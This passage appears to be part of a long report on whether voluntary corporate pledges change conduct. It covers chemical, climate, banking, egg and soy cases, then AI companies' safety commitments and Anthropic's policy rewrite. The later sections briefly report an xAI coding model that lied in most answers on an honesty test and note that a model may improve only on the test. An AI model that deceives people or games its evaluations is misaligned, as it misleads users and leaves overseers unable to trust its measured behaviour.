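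King and Lenox could test these predictions because American factories had been reporting their toxic emissions to the government since 1987. They used reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous substances counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest. They then estimated how much each facility should emit given its size and line of business, and scored the facility by how far its emissions were above or below that level. A company's score was the average of its facilities' scores, with larger facilities counting for more.

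Members polluted more than non-members of similar size and line of business, and they tended to work in dirtier parts of the industry. This fits adverse selection, but some companies had belonged to the association before the programme existed, so they did not necessarily join to hide behind it.

Members' rate of improvement is more relevant to whether the pledge constrained anyone. Between 1990 and 1996, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was 0.045 points a year, about a ninth of the typical variation in companies' annual improvement. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but that test was weak because it depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme made members worse, but more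 confident that it had not made them improve faster than other companies.

In the years after the programme's launch, non-members' annual rate of emissions reduction was about 11 percentage points higher than before, while members' rate rose by only about 2. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Anyone who looked only at members' falling emissions might have credited the programme with a reduction that other companies achieved without joining.

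The study has weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more fully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier. They may also have improved in ways the data did not cover, such as preparing for accidents. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have had more effect on non-members, by drawing attention to companies that had not signed up. If so, comparing the two groups understates the programme's effect, although members still did not improve faster because of their promise.

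King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a body set up by American nuclear plant operators. Earlier research had judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It had fewer members than Responsible Care, its members faced less competition, and it could turn to a government regulator. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. From this comparison, King and Lenox suggest that voluntary programmes may need penalties imposed by outsiders who know enough to judge each company.

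### Promises that weaken demand for regulation

A pledge that a company ignores may still do harm if it changes how others act. The political argument is that this may happen through pre-emption, in which voluntary promises weaken the demand for binding regulation and the public gets a weak promise instead of a stronger law.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents a mathematical model in which whether a company gains from self-regulation depends partly on whether a regulator might act. If there is no regulator, the possibility of self-regulation encourages activists to keep up a costly boycott until the company gives in, which benefits the activists and hurts the company. If there is a regulator, the company regulates itself to avoid government rules, and activists may continue the boycott to make those rules more likely.

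*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether companies' voluntary environmental programmes weaken demand for government regulation. The researchers ran experiments on how voters, activists and government officials responded to such programmes. The conservation group Audubon helped them reach the activists.

Fairly modest programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect on activists and officials is striking because they might be expected to know more about the subject than ordinary voters. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part, perhaps because a law seems less necessary when there are no holdouts.

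The experiments measured what people wanted, not which laws governments passed, and a modest programme is still more than an empty promise. Pre-emption is also not always harmful. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that self-regulation can be cheaper to arrange than government rules, so society may benefit if companies carry it out. The worst case combines pre-emption with decoupling, because the public then gives up the law even though companies don't change their conduct.

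The White House commitments had some of the features that would worry a sceptic. Most of the leading American developers signed them, and they intended to follow them only until regulation arrived. Later laws on safety frameworks show that the voluntary commitments did not prevent legislation everywhere, but they may have delayed or weakened it.

### When words fail to act

In *When Performativity Fails* (2016), Peter Fleming and Subhabrata Bobby Banerjee question the idea that speech changes companies. They were responding to management scholars who hoped to reform organisations from within, partly by encouraging managers to talk and think differently. They argue that these scholars put too much faith in language. As Austin recognised, a speech act works only in the right circumstances. In a company, these include what shareholders demand, what competitors do and who controls the budget.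 A new vocabulary may not change any of these.

On this view, a safety team cannot bind a company just by getting it to publish a commitment. Anthropic's explanation for dropping its pause promise fits this criticism, because the promise had not changed the competition that made it hard to keep.

The aspirational school replies that such a failure need not be final, because critics can use it to demand that the company try again. The later history of Responsible Care gives this reply some support. By 2002, the industry had replaced the original codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme that outsiders had to verify, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal government report that credited his and Lenox's research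 with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. Nick Basta, in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, called Responsible Care's evolution remarkable even if the industry had started it to head off regulation.

This was roughly what the aspirational school would predict, but it took more than a decade and depended on emissions data that the government required factories to report. Without that data, King and Lenox could not have compared members with non-members. Stronger procedures also do not prove that pollution fell as a result, and Lenox attributed the industry's overall improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. Critics of AI companies may not have a decade, since Anthropic's pause promise lasted less than two and a half years.

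### Where the two views predict different facts

Both schools expect companies to publish pledges, keep some and fall short of others. They make different predictions about five other matters.

| Matter in dispute | If talk becomes binding | If talk takes the place of action |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-through | Companies gradually do things that they were not doing before the pledge | Companies keep promises that match their existing practice and leave the rest on paper |
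| Internal enforcement | Employees use the pledge to win arguments against commercial priorities | Executives overrule employees who cite the pledge, or keep them away from important decisions |
| Outside punishment | Campaigners, customers and investors punish a company more for breaking a promise than for the same conduct without one | The company gains more from announcing the pledge than it loses by breaking it |
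| Legal effect | Courts and lawmakers turn voluntary promises into duties | Companies word their promises too vaguely to enforce and use them to argue against new laws |
| Conduct when the pledge is expensive | Companies sometimes bear the cost even though they could revise the pledge | Companies revise or break the pledge once that is cheaper than keeping it |

Expensive pledges are the best test, because both schools expect companies to keep promises that cost them little. But suitable cases are rare, because the pledge must be in force when it becomes expensive, the company must have a cheaper alternative to keeping it, and there must be some evidence that the company would have acted differently without it.

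## What happened to public pledges in other industries

These predictions are easiest to check where many companies made similar pledges and the deadlines have passed. Corporate climate targets provide the largest sample.

### Emissions targets that fell due in 2020

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020 and had reported their targets to CDP, an organisation that collects environmental information from businesses. It included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

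Of these companies, 633 (61%) reported meeting their targets and 88 reported missing them. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on their targets before the final year without having met them, although they continued to send CDP other information. Finnair's 2020 financial statements, for example, did not mention its target for that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). By then the airline had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

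A missing target is not always a broken promise, because some companies replaced theirs with a more ambitious one. But when a company had promised to cut its total emissions, the researchers could check the target against the emissions it later disclosed. About 63% of the companies with missing targets of this kind would have failed. If the same share applied to all 320 companies with missing targets, about 290 companies in total missed their targets, more than three times as many as reported doing so. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020.

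In the energy sector, only two companies reported missing their climate targets, but about 39% let their targets disappear. Counting only the reported failures would make it seem that energy companies almost always meet their targets.

As sceptics would expect, Jiang and colleagues found that companies enjoyed better press and higher environmental ratings after announcing targets, but found no significant effect when companies missed them. They measured the effect of missing a target on share price, press coverage, environmental ratings and the number of environmental proposals from shareholders.

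The 61% success rate does not show that the targets constrained any company. The study did not compare these companies with similar ones without targets, and it relied on companies' own reports. Companies with targets for 2020 were already larger and had better environmental records than others reporting to CDP. Companies whose targets disappeared also cut their emissions about as much as companies that met theirs, so whether a target was met or disappeared is a poor guide to how much the company cut.

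### Banks' net-zero promises and the selection problem

Companies that make a pledge often already differ from those that don't, which makes it hard to tell what the pledge changed. Researchers call this the selection problem, and the Net-Zero Banking Alliance is an example. Banks formed the alliance in April 2021 with United Nations support. Members promised to align their lending and investment with net-zero emissions by 2050 and to set 2030 targets for the most polluting sectors they financed.

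In *Business as Usual* (2024), Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez studied the alliance using the European Central Bank's confidential loan records. Of the 331 banking groups in the records, 34 had joined. In 2018, before the alliance existed, those 34 averaged €446 billion in assets, compared with about €30 billion for the others. Mining, which in this study includes oil and gas, also made up about three times as large a share of their loans.

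Alliance members lent more to polluters than other banks did, but they had done so before they promised anything, so that gap is a poor measure of the pledge's effect. Their lending to the sectors they had targeted fell by 20%, according to The Japan Times (2024). Banks outside the alliance cut theirs by as much, so the fall alone doesn't show that the pledge worked.

Sastry and colleagues used a method called triple differences, which compares how much more each bank cut its lending to oil companies than its other lending. Suppose a member bank cuts its oil lending by 20% and its other lending by 10%, while a non-member cuts its oil lending by 10% and leaves its other lending unchanged. Comparing only oil lending would attribute the member's extra cut of 10 percentage points to the pledge. But each bank cuts its oil lending by 10 points more than its other lending. The member is reducing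 all its lending, and there is no sign that the pledge had any effect.

The researchers also compared loans from members and non-members to the same company in the same year. This helped them rule out the possibility that members' customers simply wanted to borrow a different amount.

There was no sign that banks that joined the climate pledge cut lending to their targeted sectors because of it, and the estimates ruled out a cut of more than 2.6%. Members also did not increase their financing of renewable power projects more than other banks did. Companies that borrowed from members were no more likely to set climate targets and did not significantly reduce their emissions, although some banks argue that they can do more good by continuing to lend to polluters and pressing them to improve. Joining raised members' environmental ratings by an average of 0.77 points on a ten-point scale.

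Other methods deal with less of the selection problem. Researchers can choose or reweight a comparison group to resemble the companies that pledged, but only in ways they can measure. Comparing changes over time removes permanent differences between companies, but not differences in how they were already changing. Even triple differences can give the wrong answer if, for example, a new chief executive decides both to sign a pledge and to leave the oil business. Researchers would then credit the pledge with an exit the executive would have made anyway. Random assignment would solve the problem, but no one randomly assigns real companies to make pledges.

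Hidden good intentions of this kind would make a pledge look more effective than it was, so the finding of no effect at the banks is more convincing. The study's main weakness is that it covers at most three years after the banks joined, while their earliest targets were for 2030. A supporter of aspirational talk could reasonably say it was too early to judge.

The UN-backed climate banking alliance closed before anyone could find out whether its pledges would constrain its members. In June 2024, Republicans in the US House of Representatives attacked what they called "decarbonization collusion", and by the end of the year Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citibank and Bank of America had announced they were leaving, according to Trellis, a news site on sustainable business. Some lawmakers claimed that membership broke antitrust law, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The alliance had nearly 150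 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). The remaining members voted to close it, and it shut down on 3 October 2025, leaving its guidance on setting targets available to any bank.

Levy and Kaplan (2025) argue in *Banks retreat from climate change commitments* that the alliance collapsed more for business reasons than political ones, because such alliances never made much commercial sense. If they are right, banks had little reason to keep their promise even before political pressure ended it.

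Trellis found that all the banks leaving the alliance except Wells Fargo appeared to be keeping net-zero pledges of their own. These pledges had little in common, so outsiders lost a shared standard for comparing banks. The individual pledges may also be getting weaker. The TPI Centre's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* describes an assessment of 36 of the world's largest banks. Most of those that had updated their policies had weakened their disclosures in areas such as net-zero commitments and lending conditions for high-emission sectors.

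### The Business Roundtable statement

In August 2019, the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a statement on the purpose of a corporation. Its 181 signatories committed to delivering value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The association had previously held that corporations exist mainly to serve their shareholders. The new statement had no targets or dates, so researchers had to decide what would count as keeping it.

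In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) examined whether companies changed their governance after signing the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement, which pledged to deliver value to all stakeholders. They collected more than 600 documents from 128 listed signatories, covering the two years after the statement. Most of the companies that updated their governance guidelines in that period still committed to putting shareholders first.

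Some shareholders treated the statement as a real commitment and submitted proposals on how companies should implement it. The theory of entrapment predicts this kind of pressure from critics. All 26 companies that received a proposal opposed it, and most said explicitly that signing did not require them to change anything. This is a rare case in which companies had to explain in writing what a public commitment obliged them to do.

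The study's main weakness is that it examined documents rather than how companies treated workers or communities. A company could raise wages or cut pollution without amending its guidelines. Nearly 70% of the listed American signatories are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts require directors to put shareholders first, so their lawyers may have had good reason to keep the old wording. The study also had no comparison group.

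*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) instead compares the conduct of 141 publicly traded signatories with that of other companies, weighted to match the signatories as a group in characteristics such as size and industry. It uses records of penalties that federal agencies imposed for breaking environmental, safety and wage laws. Signatories had broken environmental and labour laws more often than their peers before signing, and the gap did not narrow afterwards. Their carbon emissions were no lower than their peers' and sometimes higher.

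The researchers acknowledge that the follow-up was short. They mainly compared 2018 with 2020, when the pandemic disrupted workplaces and inspections. Penalties also reflect only the worst conduct, so a company could have become more generous to its staff without any change in its penalty record.

A third study, Dammann and Lawrence's *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* (2024), was more favourable. It found that signatories were slightly more likely than other listed companies to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Signatories also had higher scores from the ratings company Refinitiv for their treatment of employees and communities, and those scores later improved. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found high ratings but distrust them, because earlier research had linked such scores to how much a company discloses rather than how well it behaves.

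Dammann and Lawrence interpret the statement as a costly signal, meaning one that would be too risky for a company to send insincerely. An executive who signs and then behaves badly risks public embarrassment, and that risk is greater for executives who never shared the statement's values. Investors would therefore learn something about an executive who signs.

But a statement can be informative without constraining anyone. If the executives who signed were those who already cared about their employees, investors would learn something useful from the signatures even though every company behaved as it would have without them. This is selection again, and it would be the reason the signatures were informative. Selection explains the withdrawals from Russia at least as well as the idea that the statement changed anyone's decision does.

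### Cage-free eggs

Food companies' promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens have a much better record. Sarfas's *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* reports that companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges with deadlines of 2024 or earlier, up from 89% a year before. The count covered 1,147 companies, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*. McDonald's announced in early 2024 that it had switched completely to cage-free eggs in the United States, about two years early.

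The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal protection groups, compiles and publishes these figures. It also presses companies to make the pledges, so it has reason to criticise those that fall behind, but also to show supporters that its campaigns work. Because an outside group is keeping track, it is harder for a pledge to disappear unnoticed the way the emissions targets did.

The 92% leaves out pledges with later deadlines. Companies around the world had made almost 2,500 commitments by 2023 (Open Wing Alliance, 2023), so a large share were not yet due at the end of 2024. The figure also gives a small café chain the same weight as a supermarket group. A reader replying to a post about the report by Betts (2025) suggested counting hens or eggs instead, since the rate would overstate progress if the larger buyers were falling behind.

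What counts as fulfilling a pledge can also be open to question. The Open Wing Alliance (2026) celebrated that Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs shops in airports and railway stations, had reached 100% cage-free sourcing worldwide. But the company reported that only 62% of its cage-free sourcing in Asia was physical supply. It apparently covered the rest with egg credits, which let a buyer pay for cage-free production elsewhere while still using ordinary eggs.

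The share of American laying hens kept cage-free gives a rough check on the campaigners' count. It rose from 10% to about 48% in the decade to May 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026). Farming did change, but companies' pledges were not the only cause. Eleven states had passed laws against producing or selling eggs from caged hens, and companies selling food in those states have to comply whether or not they made a pledge. The counts alone don't show how much of the change came from the pledges and how much from the laws.

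Still, the pledges probably had some effect. Farmers have to build new barns before they can supply cage-free eggs, and promises from large buyers gave them reason to expect the investment to pay off. Campaigners may also have found it easier to win the laws once big companies had said they could manage without cages. If so, the voluntary promises encouraged regulation, contrary to the theory of pre-emption.

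### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

The best evidence that a voluntary pledge changed conduct comes from Brazil. In 2006, Greenpeace published an investigation that linked soy grown on cleared Amazon land to chicken sold in European restaurants, including McDonald's. Within months, the main soy traders agreed not to buy soy grown on Amazon land cleared after July of that year. They later moved the cut-off date to July 2008. Members of the two trade associations that signed handled about 90% of Brazilian soy, so a farmer who cleared forest to plant soy had few other buyers.

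The traders, campaigners and later the government monitored the agreement together, using satellite images to find soy fields on newly cleared land. Holly Gibbs and colleagues reported in *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (2015) that nearly 30% of new soy planting in the Amazon replaced forest in the two years before the agreement, and that the share had fallen to about 1% by 2014.

Deforestation was falling across the Amazon at the time, partly because the government had tightened enforcement, so those figures cannot show how much the moratorium contributed. Robert Heilmayr and colleagues addressed this in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium Reduced Deforestation* (2020), which also uses triple differences. They compared deforestation before and after the moratorium began, on land suitable and unsuitable for soy, both in the Amazon and outside the area the moratorium covered. They estimated that the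 moratorium prevented about 18,000 square kilometres of deforestation between 2006 and 2016.

The estimate has a margin of error of 9,000 square kilometres either way, so the effect could have been 50% smaller or larger. Heilmayr and colleagues also concluded that the agreement depended on public land registers and government monitoring of deforestation. Without these, traders could not have known which farms to avoid. Farmers could comply by planting soy on old pasture and still clear forest for cattle, which the moratorium did not cover.

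Many farmers resented the moratorium because it penalised them for clearing land that Brazilian law allowed them to clear. In August 2025, Brazil's competition authority ordered the traders to suspend it while it investigated whether they had formed a cartel, though it later postponed the order until 2026. The state of Mato Grosso, the country's largest soy producer, had also passed a law that took tax benefits away from companies in such agreements. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and within days the association representing the largest traders announced it was leaving the moratorium.

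The agreement had by then lasted more than 19 years. The traders left once staying in would have cost them their tax benefits, which fits the cost model better than the idea that commitments deepen with time. If they did deepen, two decades of monitoring, routine and public credit should have made the pledge hard to abandon.

### Retreats from climate and diversity pledges

The moratorium and the banks' alliance both ended after opponents attacked them as collusion. Other companies dropped pledges on their own in 2025. In January, McDonald's, which was keeping its promise on eggs, dropped its goals for the representation of minorities and women among its staff, citing changes in the law. A month later, Google dropped its hiring targets for underrepresented groups. It had promised in 2020 to increase the share of leaders from these groups by 30% within five years, so it dropped the target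 in the year it was due.

These companies may have kept their promises only while doing so was popular, but the legal and political risks had also grown. The US Supreme Court had ruled against race-conscious university admissions in 2023, and the new administration had threatened to act against companies with diversity programmes. Keeping a pledge may have become riskier than dropping it. If so, the retreats show that the pledges could not withstand a government that opposed them, but not that they had been empty before.

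Most companies have not publicly abandoned their climate targets. Net Zero Climate's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025*, a survey of targets set by countries, regions and companies, found that the number of net-zero targets was still growing and that rollbacks remained the exception. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of companies in the US S&P 500 index disclosed a climate target in 2025. But many of those targets are at risk, and Jiang and colleagues found that targets often disappear without announcement, so the number of companies that still have a target is a poor guide to how many will meet one.

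### What the kept pledges had in common

The pledges with the best evidence of follow-through shared several features that the others mostly lacked.

| Pledge | Yes-or-no test | Date | Outside monitor | Cost of keeping it | Buyers who can refuse | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soy Moratorium | Yes | Immediate | Campaigners and government | Low until 2026 | Yes, the traders | Less deforestation, then withdrawal |
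| Cage-free eggs | Yes | Usually within ten years | Campaigners | Fairly low | Yes, the food companies | 92% of pledges due by 2024 fulfilled, by campaigners' count |
| 2020 emissions targets | Yes | 2020 | Little | Varied | Rarely | 61% reported success, effect unknown |
| Banks' net-zero pledges | Only in part | 2030 and 2050 | Limited | Potentially high | No, borrowers could use other banks | No measurable effect on lending |
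| Business Roundtable statement | No | None | None | Unclear | No | No improvement in legal violations |

Public pledges may work best when they come from buyers who can refuse to buy from suppliers that don't comply. A soy trader or restaurant chain could keep its pledge by changing what it bought, and its suppliers then had to adapt or lose the sale. A bank that refused to lend to an oil company would lose the business, and the oil company could borrow elsewhere. Companies with emissions targets often had to replace their own equipment to meet them.

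This pattern comes from five cases that were not chosen at random. Two of them had most of the favourable features at once, so nobody can say which feature was responsible. A clear test and a date were evidently not enough for the emissions targets, since nearly a third of them disappeared. An outside monitor may help. Companies that received more press coverage about greenhouse gases were more likely to meet their targets and less likely to let them disappear. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no outside monitor in its early years, and its members did not improve faster than other companies.

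Companies also choose how to word their pledges, which creates another selection problem. A company that expects to keep its pledge risks little by making it easy to check, while one that expects to struggle will prefer vague wording. Clear pledges might therefore be kept more often even if the clear wording had no effect on conduct.

By these standards, Anthropic's promise to pause resembled the banks' pledges more than the soy traders', because it lacked a clear test and could be expensive to keep. Anthropic's customers could refuse to buy an unsafe model, but only if they knew it was unsafe.

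## AI safety pledges that were kept, missed or rewritten

AI companies' pledges are only a few years old, and most of the evidence about whether they keep them comes from the companies themselves. Wang and colleagues used only this kind of evidence to score 16 companies on the White House commitments. The scores ranged from 13% for Apple, which had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, to 83% for OpenAI.

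### Scoring what companies disclose

The researchers turned the promise to study AI's risks to society, for example, into four yes-or-no indicators, one of which was whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams. A company scored a point if its publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it did. The researchers ignored press reports, leaks and outside analysis, so each company could control its score by choosing what to publish.

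The scores therefore measure what companies had shown by then, which may differ from what they had done. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven and still score badly. It could also score well by describing its work in flattering terms.

The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, but this result is especially hard to interpret because some of the companies that scored zero largely do not develop models and so had little to protect. Wang and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the commitments. The six companies with the highest overall scores all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They may be more careful than the rest, but they are also large developers with more staff to write safety documents.

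In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the French non-profit SaferAI scored the content of twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have reached only 52%. Hardly any framework set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or named the capability at which the company would pause development. A company could keep every promise in such a framework and still take risks that other dangerous industries would not accept.

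Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, graded nine companies in July 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute's seven outside reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts" by weakening or eliminating earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds.

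Several of the reviewers are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk, and four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights. These are reasons for caution about the grades, but they matter less for the finding about weakened commitments, because anyone can compare a company's old and new policies.

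### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years, and promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by that July.

OpenAI promised to give safety work 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. It had four years to do so but set no schedule within that period, so it could provide almost nothing in the first year and still claim to be on track. Outsiders could not check its progress because OpenAI published neither the total nor how much the safety team received. The promise also excluded computing power secured after July 2023, so it would cover a shrinking part of OpenAI's resources as the company grew.

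Fortune reported in May 2024, citing several people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's Superalignment team had never received anything close to the 20% share of computing power it was promised, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. By then both of the team's leaders had resigned, one complaining that the team had struggled to get computing power, and OpenAI had disbanded the team less than a year into its four-year project.

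That July, five US senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would honour the commitment. Within two weeks its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". He presented this as the promise OpenAI had made a year earlier, and gave no other figures. But the earlier promise was for research on controlling superintelligent systems, whereas safety efforts across a whole company can include testing and filtering products before release, which OpenAI would have done anyway.

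The senators had quoted the company's own words, as the theory of entrapment predicts, and Altman evidently felt he could not disown them. But his answer did not commit OpenAI to any change that outsiders could see. He may have promised more computing power than before, since he no longer limited the commitment to what the company had secured by July 2023. However, he made it much harder to tell whether the company was keeping the commitment.

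In terms of the worked example, keeping this pledge was a heavy burden, because any chip the team used was unavailable for OpenAI's products. The chance of detection probably also looked low until team members began to leave. None of this affected OpenAI's score from Wang and colleagues, because the pledge was not one of the White House commitments and the researchers did not count press reports.

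### Companies that interpret their own pledges

A company can also avoid acting on a pledge by deciding that it does not apply. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes several possible cases collected by the Midas Project, which campaigns on AI companies' conduct.

The clearest case involves xAI, because its pledge included a numerical limit. In August 2025 the company published a framework in which it pledged not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to coding models. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it can act on its own, as coding models increasingly do. Another xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, later scored 49%, just within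 the limit. The limit may have led xAI to make that model more honest, or only to make it perform better on the test.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appeared to require safeguards at that level against misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It acknowledged that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

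The dispute with Google was about which model the company had released. Google promises new risk evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that it had carried out further evaluations. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher thinks Deep Think was probably already running on that newer model, but the timing alone does not prove it.

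These accounts come from a critic, although she reports the companies' explanations. In each case the company could maintain that it had kept its pledge, and nobody outside had the authority to overrule it. The worked example leaves out the option of reading a pledge narrowly, which lets a company avoid the burden of keeping it without admitting that it has broken or revised it.

### Anthropic's policy before the 2026 rewrite

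Anthropic has published more detail about its changes than most developers, so outsiders can follow its *Responsible Scaling Policy* from version to version. In its October 2024 review of the policy's first year, the company reported several lapses besides the late tests. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as giving it several attempts and taking the best. In one area, the company had not designed the tests to leave the promised sixfold margin before the dangerous level. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk.

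Anthropic responded partly by changing the text. The October 2024 version replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates, because the company thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure. Early signs that a model could replicate itself would now trigger further testing instead of automatic level 3 safeguards. But the new version also added requirements, including a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research and a procedure for staff to criticise the company's risk assessments.

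A later revision removed a promise about timing. In 2023 Anthropic committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3" (ASL stands for AI Safety Level), according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Under this promise, the company would decide when the next set of rules applied, and how to test whether they did, before it had a model that might soon need them. Otherwise it might have to write the rules while under pressure to release the model.

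Anthropic dropped the commitment on 31 March 2025. It said in the policy's changelog that dangerous capabilities do not fall naturally into separate levels, and that it made more sense to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In the entry for that date on its website, Anthropic announced the new commitment without mentioning that it replaced an old one.

On 22 May, less than two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards. When Obsolete asked about the missing definition, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the formal process for changing it. The company later added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would require level 4. That covered only part of the original promise, which also included specifying tests to warn Anthropic when a model was approaching those capabilities.

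### The level 3 safeguards

The release of Claude Opus 4 is also the best evidence that Anthropic's policy constrained the company. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company's modelling suggested Opus 4 might help someone make a virus like the one that causes Covid-19, or a more dangerous flu. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the level 3 threshold but could not rule it out, so it added filters that check requests and answers for help with weapons, strengthened security for the model's weights, and started a programme that paid outsiders to find jailbreaks.

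Anthropic could have kept to the letter of its policy by citing the ambiguous results and releasing the model with its existing safeguards. Instead, it took on work that slowed only itself. Anthropic credits the policy with making staff treat such safeguards as a launch requirement, which is the effect the aspirational school would expect a pledge to have.

The evidence has two weaknesses. Anthropic might have built some of the filters against requests for help with biological weapons anyway, since other companies have also added them. It also made the level 3 standard easier to meet eight days before the release. The earlier version did not require protection against the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The version of 14 May extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to protect the weights against a highly skilled employee acting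 alone. It said a biological attack was more likely to involve many people using a jailbreak than an employee stealing the model. That is plausible, but the timing makes it hard to know whether the company would have met the old standard.

It is also unclear how much the safeguards cost. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had introduced them "at reasonable costs". Amodei later listed strict biological filtering among the company's responsible choices, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepted that these choices had come at substantial cost. But even a substantial cost is probably well below that of stopping the training of a new model, which the policy also promised if safeguards were not ready.

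### The February 2026 rewrite

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic separated the measures it would take regardless of its competitors from those it thought the whole industry should take, and moved the strongest protections into the second group. It also replaced some requirements with public goals in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", which it described as targets to grade itself against rather than hard commitments.

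Anthropic's main reason was that one developer cannot control the risk from all of them. It argued that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Kaplan told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Duffy and Eadicicco, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*). He told Transformer that the company had hoped its original commitments might lead to a treaty or legislation, which had not happened, and that if it stopped training advanced models alone, it would lose credibility when talking about the risks.

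Some of the higher safeguards also looked impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said that defining its higher levels loosely enough to meet them would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

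The company acknowledged that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while rivals went ahead. It removed the promise before that happened, so critics could not accuse it of breaking its word, but they also never learned whether the company would have kept the promise.

Holden Karnofsky objected that hard pledges distort the risk assessments they depend on. When a model passes some tests for a dangerous capability and fails others, staff can be cautious if declaring it dangerous only means another month of work on filters, but everyone involved has a strong reason to find the evidence unconvincing if it means an open-ended halt while competitors take the company's customers. Karnofsky called this pressure "enormous", according to Gallagher, though he did not think it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments.

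He also thought the old goals were too ambitious to motivate people. He wrote that a runner aiming for a personal record over five kilometres will probably finish faster than one aiming for the world record, and that a safety team may likewise achieve more with a target it can reach.

Karnofsky's argument about pressure is consistent with what happened in May 2025, when the evidence was ambiguous but the safeguards were affordable and Anthropic introduced them. But the argument also supports other remedies. The pressure exists because the company that would lose money by stopping also decides whether its model is dangerous. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and let outside experts make that decision. Its new policy does require outside review of some risk reports, but the reviewers can only publish their opinions.

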